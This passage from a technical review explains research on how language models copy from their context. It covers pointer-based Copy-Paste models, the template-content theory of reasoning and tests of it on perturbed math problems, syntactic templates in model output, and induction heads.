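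In another experiment, models fine-tuned to answer questions from Wikipedia paragraphs could access the paragraphs only through the pointer. The attention layers handling the question and answer could not read them. With five irrelevant paragraphs mixed in, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had with full access. However, the pointer's keys came from vectors the network had already computed for each paragraph, so the pointer did not have to find the answer from the words alone.

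Godey and Artzi also used SpamLang, an artificial language in which every text is one randomly chosen symbol, repeated. After the first symbol, the model only has to copy. The accuracy of ordinary models with 135 million parameters fell as the vocabulary grew, to 34% at 512,000 symbols. Copy-Paste models solved the task at every vocabulary size, from 8,000 symbols up.

The pointer also changed the rest of the network. On a random sequence repeated once, 128 tokens in all, the ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters used 13 to 15 induction heads to copy the second half, and the Copy-Paste models used four. Copy-Paste models with full or hybrid attention still copied almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequence grew. The pointer seems to do copying that ordinary models spread across many heads.

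### Why the pointer helps

It would be natural to assume that the pointer helps because it copies well. Godey and Artzi argue that most of the benefit comes from training. To adjust the weights, the training algorithm first calculates how the error would change if each logit changed slightly. This list of numbers, the gradient, has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. It then has to pass back through the unembedding matrix to reach the other layers:

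$$g_h = W^{\top} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient for the logits and $g_h$ is the gradient that reaches the final vector. In the smallest models, $g_z$ has 49,152 entries and $g_h$ has 576, so many different values of $g_z$ produce the same $g_h$. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95% to 99% of the gradient's length is lost at this step in several well-known model families. The pointer's gradient has far fewer entries, one for each position in the context instead of one for each token in the vocabulary. Early in a text, up to 85% of its length gets through.

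Two experiments support this explanation. Godey and Artzi first kept the pointer but blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the network. Only about a quarter of the improvement remained, and the average probability of the copy token fell from 0.21 to 0.046. They also trained models on single bytes of text instead of tokens. Because there are only 257 possible outputs and the final vector has 576 numbers, the unembedding loses none of the gradient. The byte-level model gave its pointer slightly more weight than the token-level model did, but the pointer brought no improvement. Copy-Paste models with 1.7 billion parameters also predicted tokens better even where the copy token's probability was near zero, which suggests that training had improved the network as a whole.

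Blocking the gradient removes a training signal, but it also stops the network from learning vectors that the pointer can search, so the pointer would likely be worse even if the unembedding lost nothing. The byte-level test avoids this problem, but its contexts were 2,048 bytes long, or roughly 500 tokens of text, which left less to copy from. Both experiments used one training run per model.

In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) disputes the claim that the lost gradient does harm. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the other layers still trains the unembedding matrix, and performance dropped sharply when Murugan removed that part from the matrix's update. Murugan also tried several other routes for sending the missing part back into the network, but none did better than well-tuned ordinary training. None of those routes was a pointer, and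 the largest model had about 2.3 million parameters, so these results don't rule out a benefit in models hundreds of times larger.

Murugan's objection to SpamLang is stronger. In the first version of the task, each symbol appeared about 300 times in training, but each text repeated a single symbol 64 times, so with the largest vocabulary the model saw only about five separate texts per symbol. An ordinary model has to learn an output vector for each symbol, and five texts may be too few. A pointer only has to learn once to choose an earlier position, which works for any symbol, even one it has never seen. That difference would explain why Copy-Paste models succeed, even if lost gradients aren't the reason. The pointer clearly improves training, and its gradient accounts for much of the improvement, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether the improvement comes from getting around the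 unembedding.

### Copying through the ordinary output

The gate shows which output supplied a token's probability, but it doesn't separate pointing from continuing, because the ordinary output can copy too. In See and colleagues' pointer-generator, the ordinary output receives an average of the article's vectors, weighted by the same attention that the pointer uses. Even the version without a pointer reproduced "his administration is confident it will be able to" from the article about Buhari before it went wrong at "thwart".

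Wilber and colleagues saw the same thing at the ends of sentences, where the pointer-generator relied almost entirely on its ordinary output. The last five tokens of a sentence, including the full stop, also appeared in the article in 52% of cases, compared with 12% in human summaries. The gate marked these full stops as newly written, although many finished a copied phrase.

Conversely, the formula can credit the pointer for a word that the model would have predicted from training. The pointer computes its query from everything the network has worked out so far, including what it has recalled from training. If that information favors "the" as the next word, the pointer can put its weight on a "the" somewhere in the context. A swap test could reveal this. If someone replaced that "the", the model would probably still write "the", using another occurrence or the ordinary output.

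How well a gate separates the two modes therefore depends on how well the rest of the network copies. Einolghozati and colleagues' recurrent network got many unchanged messages wrong without its pointer, so a closed gate was fairly good evidence that the model was not copying. A closed gate is much weaker evidence in a transformer. The Copy-Paste models still had a few induction heads, which act through the ordinary output, so the gate's value does not reflect what they do.

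## The theory that answers are templates filled with content

Yang and colleagues posted their theory in 2023 as *Explaining the Complex Task Reasoning of Large Language Models with Template-Content Structure*, and later renamed the paper *Parrot Mind*. They wanted to know how a model that imitates its training text, as a parrot imitates speech, could solve problems it has never seen. They argue that solutions to problems of one kind share a fixed framework, which the model has to learn only once.

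### Template tokens and content tokens

Template tokens are the words that stay the same in every answer to one kind of problem. Content tokens are the names, numbers and other details that vary. In the roses answer, "So we can set up an equation" is template, while "Mary", "6" and "16" are content. Yang and colleagues count the prompt (the instructions and worked examples) as template and the question as content.

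The two types differ in what they depend on. A template token depends only on earlier template tokens, whereas a content token can depend on both types. To define this exactly, take two unfinished answers, $a_{1:t}$ and $a'_{1:t}$, to questions $q$ and $q'$ with the same prompt $p$. Suppose their template and content tokens fall at the same positions and their template tokens are identical. An ideal model $\mathcal{M}$ must then write the same type of token next in both answers. If that type is template, it must write the same token:

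$$\mathcal{M}(p, q, a_{1:t}) = \mathcal{M}(p, q', a'_{1:t})$$

The theory assumes that natural language can be divided, at least approximately, into templates and content. If the name in a problem changes from Mary to Anna and a number changes from 16 to 18, the template stays the same, so the model still writes "So we can set up an equation" at the same point.

Yang and colleagues propose that a model fills a template with content through "template-dependent pointing", which they illustrate with the chicken-and-rabbit problem. Chickens and rabbits in a cage have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the task is to find how many of each there are. A template for the answer might begin "Let x be the number of OBJECT 1 and y the number of OBJECT 2, so x + y = VALUE 1". The words around each gap indicate what belongs in it, and the model finds "chickens", "rabbits" and "35" in the question. The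 same template works for a quiz with 35 questions, where the two objects are correct and wrong answers.

The next equation in the chicken-and-rabbit solution is 2x + 4y = 94. The question contains the 94 but not the 2 or the 4, which are the numbers of legs on a chicken and a rabbit. Both numbers are content, because they would be different for other animals, but the model can't point to them. It has to supply them from its weights, with "chickens" and "rabbits" as cues. So even in the theory's standard example, the model can't get all of the content by pointing.

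### Why templates would make reasoning learnable

The argument starts from the fact that no training set could cover all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues also give a formal version based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of a given design can sort into two classes in every possible way. For transformers, this number grows only polynomially with the length of the text, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially, so a transformer of practical size can't learn arbitrary rules for responding to long texts.

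Something about language must therefore reduce what a model has to learn, and the theory proposes that it is the template. All chicken-and-rabbit problems share a template, so the model needs to learn one template for each kind of problem instead of one answer for each problem. The theory assumes that models can fill in a template's gaps, since they already need this ability for familiar tasks such as finding the names of people and places in a text. A model that has learned the template from a single training example could then solve every problem of that kind.

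The counting argument shows only that language must have some regularity a model can use. That regularity could just as well be a set of general rules about quantities, which the model applies differently to each problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use templates.

### Templates inside templates

A single level of templates works poorly when problems vary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about how old Melanie will be in some number of years. Her name and the numbers 18 and 10 can be content, but "current age" and "in ... years" determine that the model should add, so they have to be part of the template, which is then useful only for questions about ages. In a problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 less than half as many coconut trees, and the solver must find the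 total number of trees. A template for the whole answer would fit only problems in which the solver halves a number, subtracts from the half and adds the result to the original number.

In the nested version of the theory, the content of one template can be a smaller template with its own gaps. The outer template for the problem about Randy's trees is to work out an intermediate value before the final one. Inside it, a smaller template turns "half" into "/2 =", and a still smaller one is the calculation "60/2=30". Each can come from a different training text. A token can depend on tokens at its own level and at outer levels, but not on tokens at inner levels.

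Templates from different texts can combine if their gaps take the same information. "Based on the formula" and "according to the equation" are both followed by an equation, so a model can swap one phrase for the other without changing what comes next. A model that has learned ten options at each of three levels, or 30 pieces in total, can build 1,000 complete templates. Adding levels increases the number of pieces only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of combinations.

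Nesting also makes it clearer that the theory assumes the ability to calculate new results instead of explaining it. A model can learn a result such as "60/2=30" from a training text. For results that no training text contains, Yang and colleagues introduce "virtual training samples", texts the model could produce through an assumed ability to generalise. They treat these as if they had been in the training data, which simplifies the proofs.

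### What the theorems prove

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow the template-content structure. They divide the work among three functions: $f_T$ extracts information from the template tokens, $f_C$ extracts it from the content tokens, and $g$ combines the two to give the next token:

$$a_{t+1} = g\big(f_T(p, q, a_{1:t}),\; f_C(p, q, a_{1:t})\big)$$

When the next token is a template token, $g$ does not use the output of $f_C$. An earlier theorem showed that transformers can approximate any continuous function between sequences as closely as desired. The paper extends this theorem to transformers that read only earlier tokens, as language models do. So for each of the three functions there is a transformer that approximates it, and a larger transformer can contain all three.

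But the same theorem guarantees that there are transformers in which every template token depends on every name and number. The theorem is about what a transformer can represent, so it doesn't show which kind training produces.

Another theorem covers new problems. Suppose a model already keeps its templates independent of content, some training text contains the right template, and the model can reproduce that text. Its answer to a new question of the same kind will then have the same template tokens as that text. The proof goes token by token, showing that if the template has matched so far, the next template token must match too. The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem also doesn't cover content, so a model could satisfy it while getting every number in the roses solution wrong.

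### Experiments with replaced contents

To see whether real models behave like this, Yang and colleagues used a task in which the model takes the last letters of four words and joins them together. GPT-4 wrote a model answer with lines such as "The last letter of ... is ...". The team then filled it with many different sets of common words and their letters, and gave the finished texts to nine models. At each position they compared the models' predictions across the versions. With $N$ versions and $p_i(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ in version $i$, the variance of the output is

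$$V = \sum_v \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p_i(v) - \bar{p}(v)\big)^2$$

where $\bar{p}(v)$ is the average over all versions. The team rescaled $V$ to lie between 0, when the prediction is identical in every version, and 1, when the model is certain of a different token each time. Under the theory, $V$ should be low for template tokens and high for content tokens.

The table gives results for six of the models. The AUC measures how well the variance separates content positions from template positions. The difference of mean variance is the average variance at content positions minus the average at template positions.

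| Model | AUC | Difference of mean variance | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 335 million parameters | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.99 | 0.72 | 9.6% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16.6% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 1.00 | 0.82 | 28.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a clearer separation of template and content is associated with better reasoning. The models do separate the two, but the link to reasoning is weaker than it appears. The difference of mean variance rises whenever a model predicts the correct content more confidently, so it would rise with accuracy even if templates played no role. (The zero for OPT rests on an earlier report that those models could not write step-by-step answers.) Llama-2-70B separated template from content perfectly and still got more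 than 70% of the problems wrong, so a fixed template doesn't ensure correct content.

The test also doesn't show pointing, because the last letter of "apple" is usually not a separate token in the question, so the model has to know or work out the spelling. And because the models were reading an answer GPT-4 had written, low variance shows that their predictions were stable, but it doesn't show that they would have produced the same template themselves.

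The same measure can sort tokens in a new text. A person labels only the prompt, and the program marks a later word as content if the variance at its first token exceeds a threshold. With Llama-2-70B, the labels mostly matched what a person would choose. In one exception, the program mislabelled two words in the phrase "gave 43 seashells to Sam". The model had predicted "gave Sam 43 seashells", which means the same but puts the template and content words in a different order. A token's type therefore depends partly on which wording the model predicts, although the theory assumes one correct classification.

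Yang and colleagues collected 100 chicken-and-rabbit problems and had GPT-4 write five answers to each. They trained Llama-2-7B on these, replacing the contents, including the numbers, with new ones as training went on. The model did better on test problems than models trained without replacements or with random synonyms. The synonym comparison was meant to rule out a general benefit from more varied text. But the replacements may have helped simply because new numbers give the model new correctly solved problems, while synonyms only reword old ones.

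### When names and numbers change the steps

In some problems, the template depends on the content, because a number in the problem determines the correct steps. Suppose a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call takes two multiplications and an addition, which give $31, but an 8-minute call takes one multiplication, which gives $4.80.

The prices come from a problem that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and restricted the values so that each problem and its answer remained valid. They then generated 50 versions of every problem and tested 25 models. A model that works as the template theory describes should take the same steps in all 50 versions. Most models scored higher on the original problems than on the new versions,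 and Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets of 100 problems differed by more than 12 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models fail because they reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Yang and colleagues propose something similar, but they use learned steps to explain why models succeed on new problems.

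The failures are less general than they first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight, though with only 100 original problems the test could still miss small drops. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The remaining causes varied. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began with a list of the given quantities, which suggests that the model had trouble tracking what each number referred to. That would be a failure of pointing, with the template intact. Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B had drops for which Długosz and colleagues found no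 explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

A model can get a problem wrong by taking the wrong steps or by making a mistake in the right ones, and a drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) distinguished these errors in 100 GSM8K problems, after replacing their numbers with numbers from six ranges, the highest between one and ten million. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into a Python program. If the program gave the right result, the steps were sound and the error lay in the arithmetic or in copying a number. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with this method in 197.

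Under the template theory, larger numbers should make the arithmetic harder but not affect the steps. In eight of the nine models, however, errors in the steps became more common as the numbers grew. The rate of these errors rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by about 4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo between the lowest range of numbers and the highest. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, showed almost no increase. Pointing also failed sometimes. Qwen 2.5 7B miscopied a number from the question in 4 of 100 sampled answers with the largest numbers.

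Random replacements can miss the names and numbers that cause the most trouble. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for them by changing one detail at a time and keeping the versions in which the model's solution moved furthest from its own correct solutions to the same problem. Moderate distances usually meant small arithmetic errors, and large ones often meant that the reasoning had broken down. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.6% lower on the versions explored in this search than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%, and for Llama-3.1-70B the drop in the search was only 2.3%. Because the search targets failures, it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use, but it shows that content can change the steps even in fairly large models.

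Mondorf and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on some of the versions it had got wrong. Training on the hardest third raised its accuracy on problems whose templates were not in the training set from 69% to 83%, while training on the easiest third raised it only to 73%. Yang and colleagues' training experiment tested one kind of problem, so its gain could have come from learning that template better. In Mondorf and colleagues' experiment, the gain carried over to other templates, so the model may have learned smaller pieces that the problems share, as in the nested theory, or become better at handling unfamiliar numbers in general.

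Extra information can change the steps too. In another test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Across problems like this, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn such statements into operations because training problems rarely contain unnecessary information. But a reader might wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis if they don't matter. When the extra statement is clearly irrelevant, GPT-4o, which was in the original test, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 both lose almost no accuracy.

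Other recent tests also find stronger models more stable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 problems in seven ways. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems included distracting material, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), all the recent models tested still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, though the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic may explain some of the gap.

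The strongest models therefore come closest to the one-way dependence that the theory requires. But this isn't strong evidence for templates, because a model that worked out each problem from general rules would also take the same steps when only the names and numbers changed.

### Grammatical templates in model output

More direct evidence that models learn templates comes from grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, labelled every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech and looked for syntactic templates, which are sequences of labels that recur often. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the template article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

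When nine models summarised film reviews, between 89% and nearly 100% of their summaries contained at least one common template six words long, compared with 46% of summaries written by people. Part of the gap comes from length, since a longer text has more room for templates. Per word, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o used them about as often as people did, while Llama-3-70B used them nearly four times as often. The gap was smaller in reviews of medical evidence, which follow strict conventions. There, 83% of the human texts contained a template, compared with an average of 88% for the models. Choosing words more randomly hardly changed how often OLMo's film summaries contained templates.

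OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could look there for the source of its templates. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The list included 75% of OLMo's templates but only 33% of randomly chosen patterns that were not templates. OLMo also learned the templates early. In the first saved version, after 4 billion tokens of training, text that matched a template already had a perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other sequences.

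The match with the training data is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same list included 73% of the templates in human texts. The paper's abstract gives 35% for human writing, but the detailed results report a figure of about that size for the random patterns. People and models both use common English constructions, which a model could have learned as general grammar. The evidence that models depend more heavily on a few patterns is how often some models repeat them.

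Shaib and colleagues also gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that appear thousands of times in its training data. It continued 5.3% of them word for word, and 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. The extra cases often had synonyms or different numbers in otherwise unchanged sentences. In one, the training text and OLMo's output had the same sentence about industrial rents, except that the price per square foot was $13.92 in one and $5.94 in the other. This looks very much like a template with a gap for a number. But in Yang and colleagues' theory, the model should fill such a gap by pointing to the context, and the experiment did not trace where OLMo got its number.

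## Induction heads: the circuit that repeats what followed before

The template theory depends on a model finding the right item in its context, but it doesn't explain how the model does so. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models without MLPs, can do part of this search. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It can't fill every gap in a template, because it works only when something in the text occurs twice. But it works for almost any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

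### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and a few sentences later the text so far ends in "Mrs". (Real models split "Dursley" into several tokens, but it is simpler to treat it as one.) The circuit that predicts "Dursley" as the next token needs two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, whether or not the information turns out to be useful. At "Dursley", for example, it adds a vector that means "the token before this one was Mrs".

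The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query matches any key with the mark "the token before this one was Mrs". "Dursley" has that mark, so the head attends to it rather than to the first "Mrs". The head's value and output matrices then pass on the identity of "Dursley" and raise that token's logit.

As a formula, the induction head's attention score for position $j$, seen from position $i$, is roughly

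$$s_{ij} \approx x_i^{\top} M\, x_{j-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ and $M$ combines the relevant matrices of both heads. The product is large when $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ represent the same token. The token at $j$ itself has almost no effect on the score, although it determines what the head copies.

Here is an example with numbers. Suppose the score is 4 at "Dursley" and 0 at nine other positions. Softmax gives "Dursley" an attention weight of

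$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9} = \frac{54.6}{63.6} \approx 0.86$$

If full attention would add 5 to the logit of "Dursley", this head adds 0.86 × 5, or about 4.3. That multiplies the odds of "Dursley" by about 73. If its probability was 1% before (odds of 1 to 99), its odds are now 73 to 99, a probability of about 42%.

The same score would be nearly useless in a longer text. If 999 other positions have scores of 0, the attention on "Dursley" falls to 0.05 and its probability rises only from 1% to 1.3%. The head would need a score of about 8.7 to bring the attention back to 0.86. When there is no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token of the text, which adds almost nothing to the output.

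After the model writes "Dursley", that token becomes the new A, and the head attends to the token that followed "Dursley" earlier. An induction head can therefore repeat a name of several tokens or an entire sentence. It also passes the swap test, because the same two heads would have raised the logit of "Jones" if the story had said "Mrs Jones".

The rule also causes mistakes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads had formed. The model became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

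### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" depends only on the word "Dursley" and its position, not on the word before it. A query at the second "Mrs" therefore has nothing to match. An earlier layer has to copy information about the previous word into the position of "Dursley".

One-layer models copy more crudely. In the one Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying heads, which attend to earlier words that could plausibly come next. After "Mrs", such a head might attend to any surname in the story, however the story had used it. These heads also make odd mistakes, because one set of weights determines which words a head attends to and another determines which words it makes more likely. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

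Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = a\,k_j + (1-a)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $a$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With mixed keys, a single layer has everything an induction head needs. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, while ordinary one-layer models never did.

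Two layers can also produce the same behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. At the second "Mrs", the earlier head finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the word there.

### Scores for matching and copying

Researchers usually look for induction heads in a large model by testing every head on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random so that the only clue to the next one is what followed the current token last time. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" just because surnames often follow "Mrs".

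The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it for a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice in a row:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The token at position $N+t$, in the second copy, first appeared at position $t$, and position $t+1$ comes right after that. A perfect induction head scores 1. With $N$ = 1,000, a head that spread its attention evenly would score less than 0.001. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and the best reach 0.98.

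A second score measures whether the head promotes the token it attends to. One version uses only the weights. Multiplying the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices together gives one large matrix that shows how attending to each token would change every logit. With $\lambda_k$ for the eigenvalues of this matrix, the copying score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

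A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that raise their own logits, so a head whose eigenvalues are all positive scores 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that the tokens raise their own logits only on average, since a matrix with all positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it reads. Other researchers measure copying with direct logit attribution while the model runs.

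High copying scores are too common to identify induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order, starting with those that copied least. The model's total copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute. For this reason, some researchers use only the prefix-matching score.

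But a head can attend to the right token and then make it less likely. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinarily trained model suppressed the correct token. Requiring a high score on both measures leaves few heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were in the top 5% on both, and two or three would be there by chance if the scores were unrelated. How many heads count as induction heads depends a good deal on where researchers set the threshold.

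### What breaks when the heads are gone

Olsson and colleagues also tested how much of a model's ability to learn from its context depends on these heads. They compared the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the token that came next, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A model that makes good use of earlier text should have a lower loss at the 500th. They then removed heads one at a time from small models with up to six layers, in more than 50,000 ablations.

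In small models without MLPs, almost all of the improvement between the two tokens came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were its main cause. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Their evidence for those models was mostly a correlation in timing. Induction heads form at the same stage of training when models become better at using context.

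In the models without MLPs, removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can predict some tokens both from the context and from what it learned in training. If an ablation damages its ability to predict them from training, the context makes a bigger difference, and the score goes up even though the model has become worse. This matters for separating pointing from continuing, because the score measures how much the context adds to the predictions a model can make from training alone.

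Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) later ran ablations on larger models in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of random tokens with complicated patterns of repetition. When they removed all the induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage.

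Other heads seem to matter more for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more, while removing induction heads harmed the prediction of later tokens in ordinary text more. Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, as Olsson and colleagues hypothesized, therefore depends on what counts as in-context learning.

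*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) complicates the evidence from small models as well. Saldaña Ulloa tested eight small open models, each of which had a head with a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, and removed the top head from each. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, this harmed the model's ability to complete copied sequences more than removing any of 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not statistically significant.

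Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP block in the same layer instead of the head, and the damage was similar or greater. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Yet the basic circuit doesn't need MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, and the model learned the matching task.

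The comparison is uneven because an MLP block is much larger than a single head. Removing an MLP block could disturb the vectors that every later layer receives, including those unrelated to copying. This weakens the usual inference from ablation, because a component whose removal makes copying fail may do the copying itself or may only keep the rest of the network working normally.

The weak results in GPT-2 don't show that its induction heads are unimportant either, because a model can have spare induction heads. The largest ordinary models that Godey and Artzi trained, for example, had more than a dozen. Heads can also compensate for each other. In Pythia-160M, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the induction scores of some heads rose as those of others fell.

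### Matching more than one token

The basic rule, which matches a single previous token exactly, describes only part of what real induction heads do. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of each head in a two-layer model with a simple rule and measured how much of the head's benefit remained. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the token before" preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, "attend to exact matches, or otherwise to the first token" preserved about 65%. Adding matches two tokens long preserved another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

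Longer matches are useful because a single word often doesn't narrow down what comes next. In a novel, hundreds of different words may follow "the", but far fewer follow "sat on the". A run of $n$ tokens is called an n-gram, and programs that predicted text by counting n-grams were standard long before neural networks. Long n-grams are more informative than short ones but rarer, so these programs usually mixed the predictions from several lengths.

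D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction circuit can do this mixing automatically. In their construction, several heads in the first layer each copy a different earlier token, so every position has a record of the last $k$ tokens before it. A head in the second layer compares that record with the most recent $k$ tokens of the text. If $n_s$ of them match at position $s$, the head attends to that position in proportion to $e^{\beta n_s}$. In the simplest version, the probability of a token $m$ is

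$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$. The number $\beta$ sets how strict the matching is. When it is very large, only the best matches count, and when it is smaller, partial matches contribute too.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 2. The table shows an invented text with 15 earlier positions to choose from.

| Tokens that match | Positions | Weight of each | Share of attention | Share without the full match |
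|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 54.6 | 58% | none |
| One | 4 | 7.4 | 31% | 75% |
| Neither | 10 | 1 | 11% | 25% |

A full match gets most of the attention when there is one. Otherwise, the attention shifts to partial matches, so the circuit needs no separate rule for falling back on shorter n-grams. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that attention on the special token marking the beginning of a text adds the same small amount to every possible prediction. This keeps one or two chance matches from making the model too confident.

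They then trained two-layer transformers, including ordinary ones with MLPs, on sequences from random sources in which each token depended on the two before it. The models developed the same circuit. When sequences with the same most recent token tended to continue similarly, the models also learned to weight a match on that token more heavily than a match on the older one. The experiment shows that training can produce this solution in tiny models with a vocabulary of five tokens, but it doesn't show whether large models use it.

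A larger model shows a similar pattern. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Positions that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as other positions at the same distance. The ratio was 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. The advantage seems to level off, since the last ratio would have been above 8 if a third matching token had multiplied attention by as much as the second did. Oskin, however, considers this the same exponential rule that D'Angelo and colleagues describe.

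Oskin's measurements also show that this is a small part of attention. About 60% of all attention went to positions such as the first token, which heads attend to when they contribute nothing. Of the rest, only 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one. A variant that matches a vector from the middle layers instead of the token accounted for another 1.7%. Novels probably contain less repetition than computer code, so the share may be higher in other kinds of text.

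### Matching on meaning, sound and situation

Some heads find the right place to copy from even when the nearby words differ. Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from earlier text with a rule that always picked the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of words. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In one such case, the text had reached "said the", and the heads copied "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. In roughly 80% of these cases, the place the heads attended to shared no preceding word with the current text. The heads often attended to a passage about the same scene or person. Oskin did not remove any heads, so the evidence shows what they attend to but not whether the model needs them.

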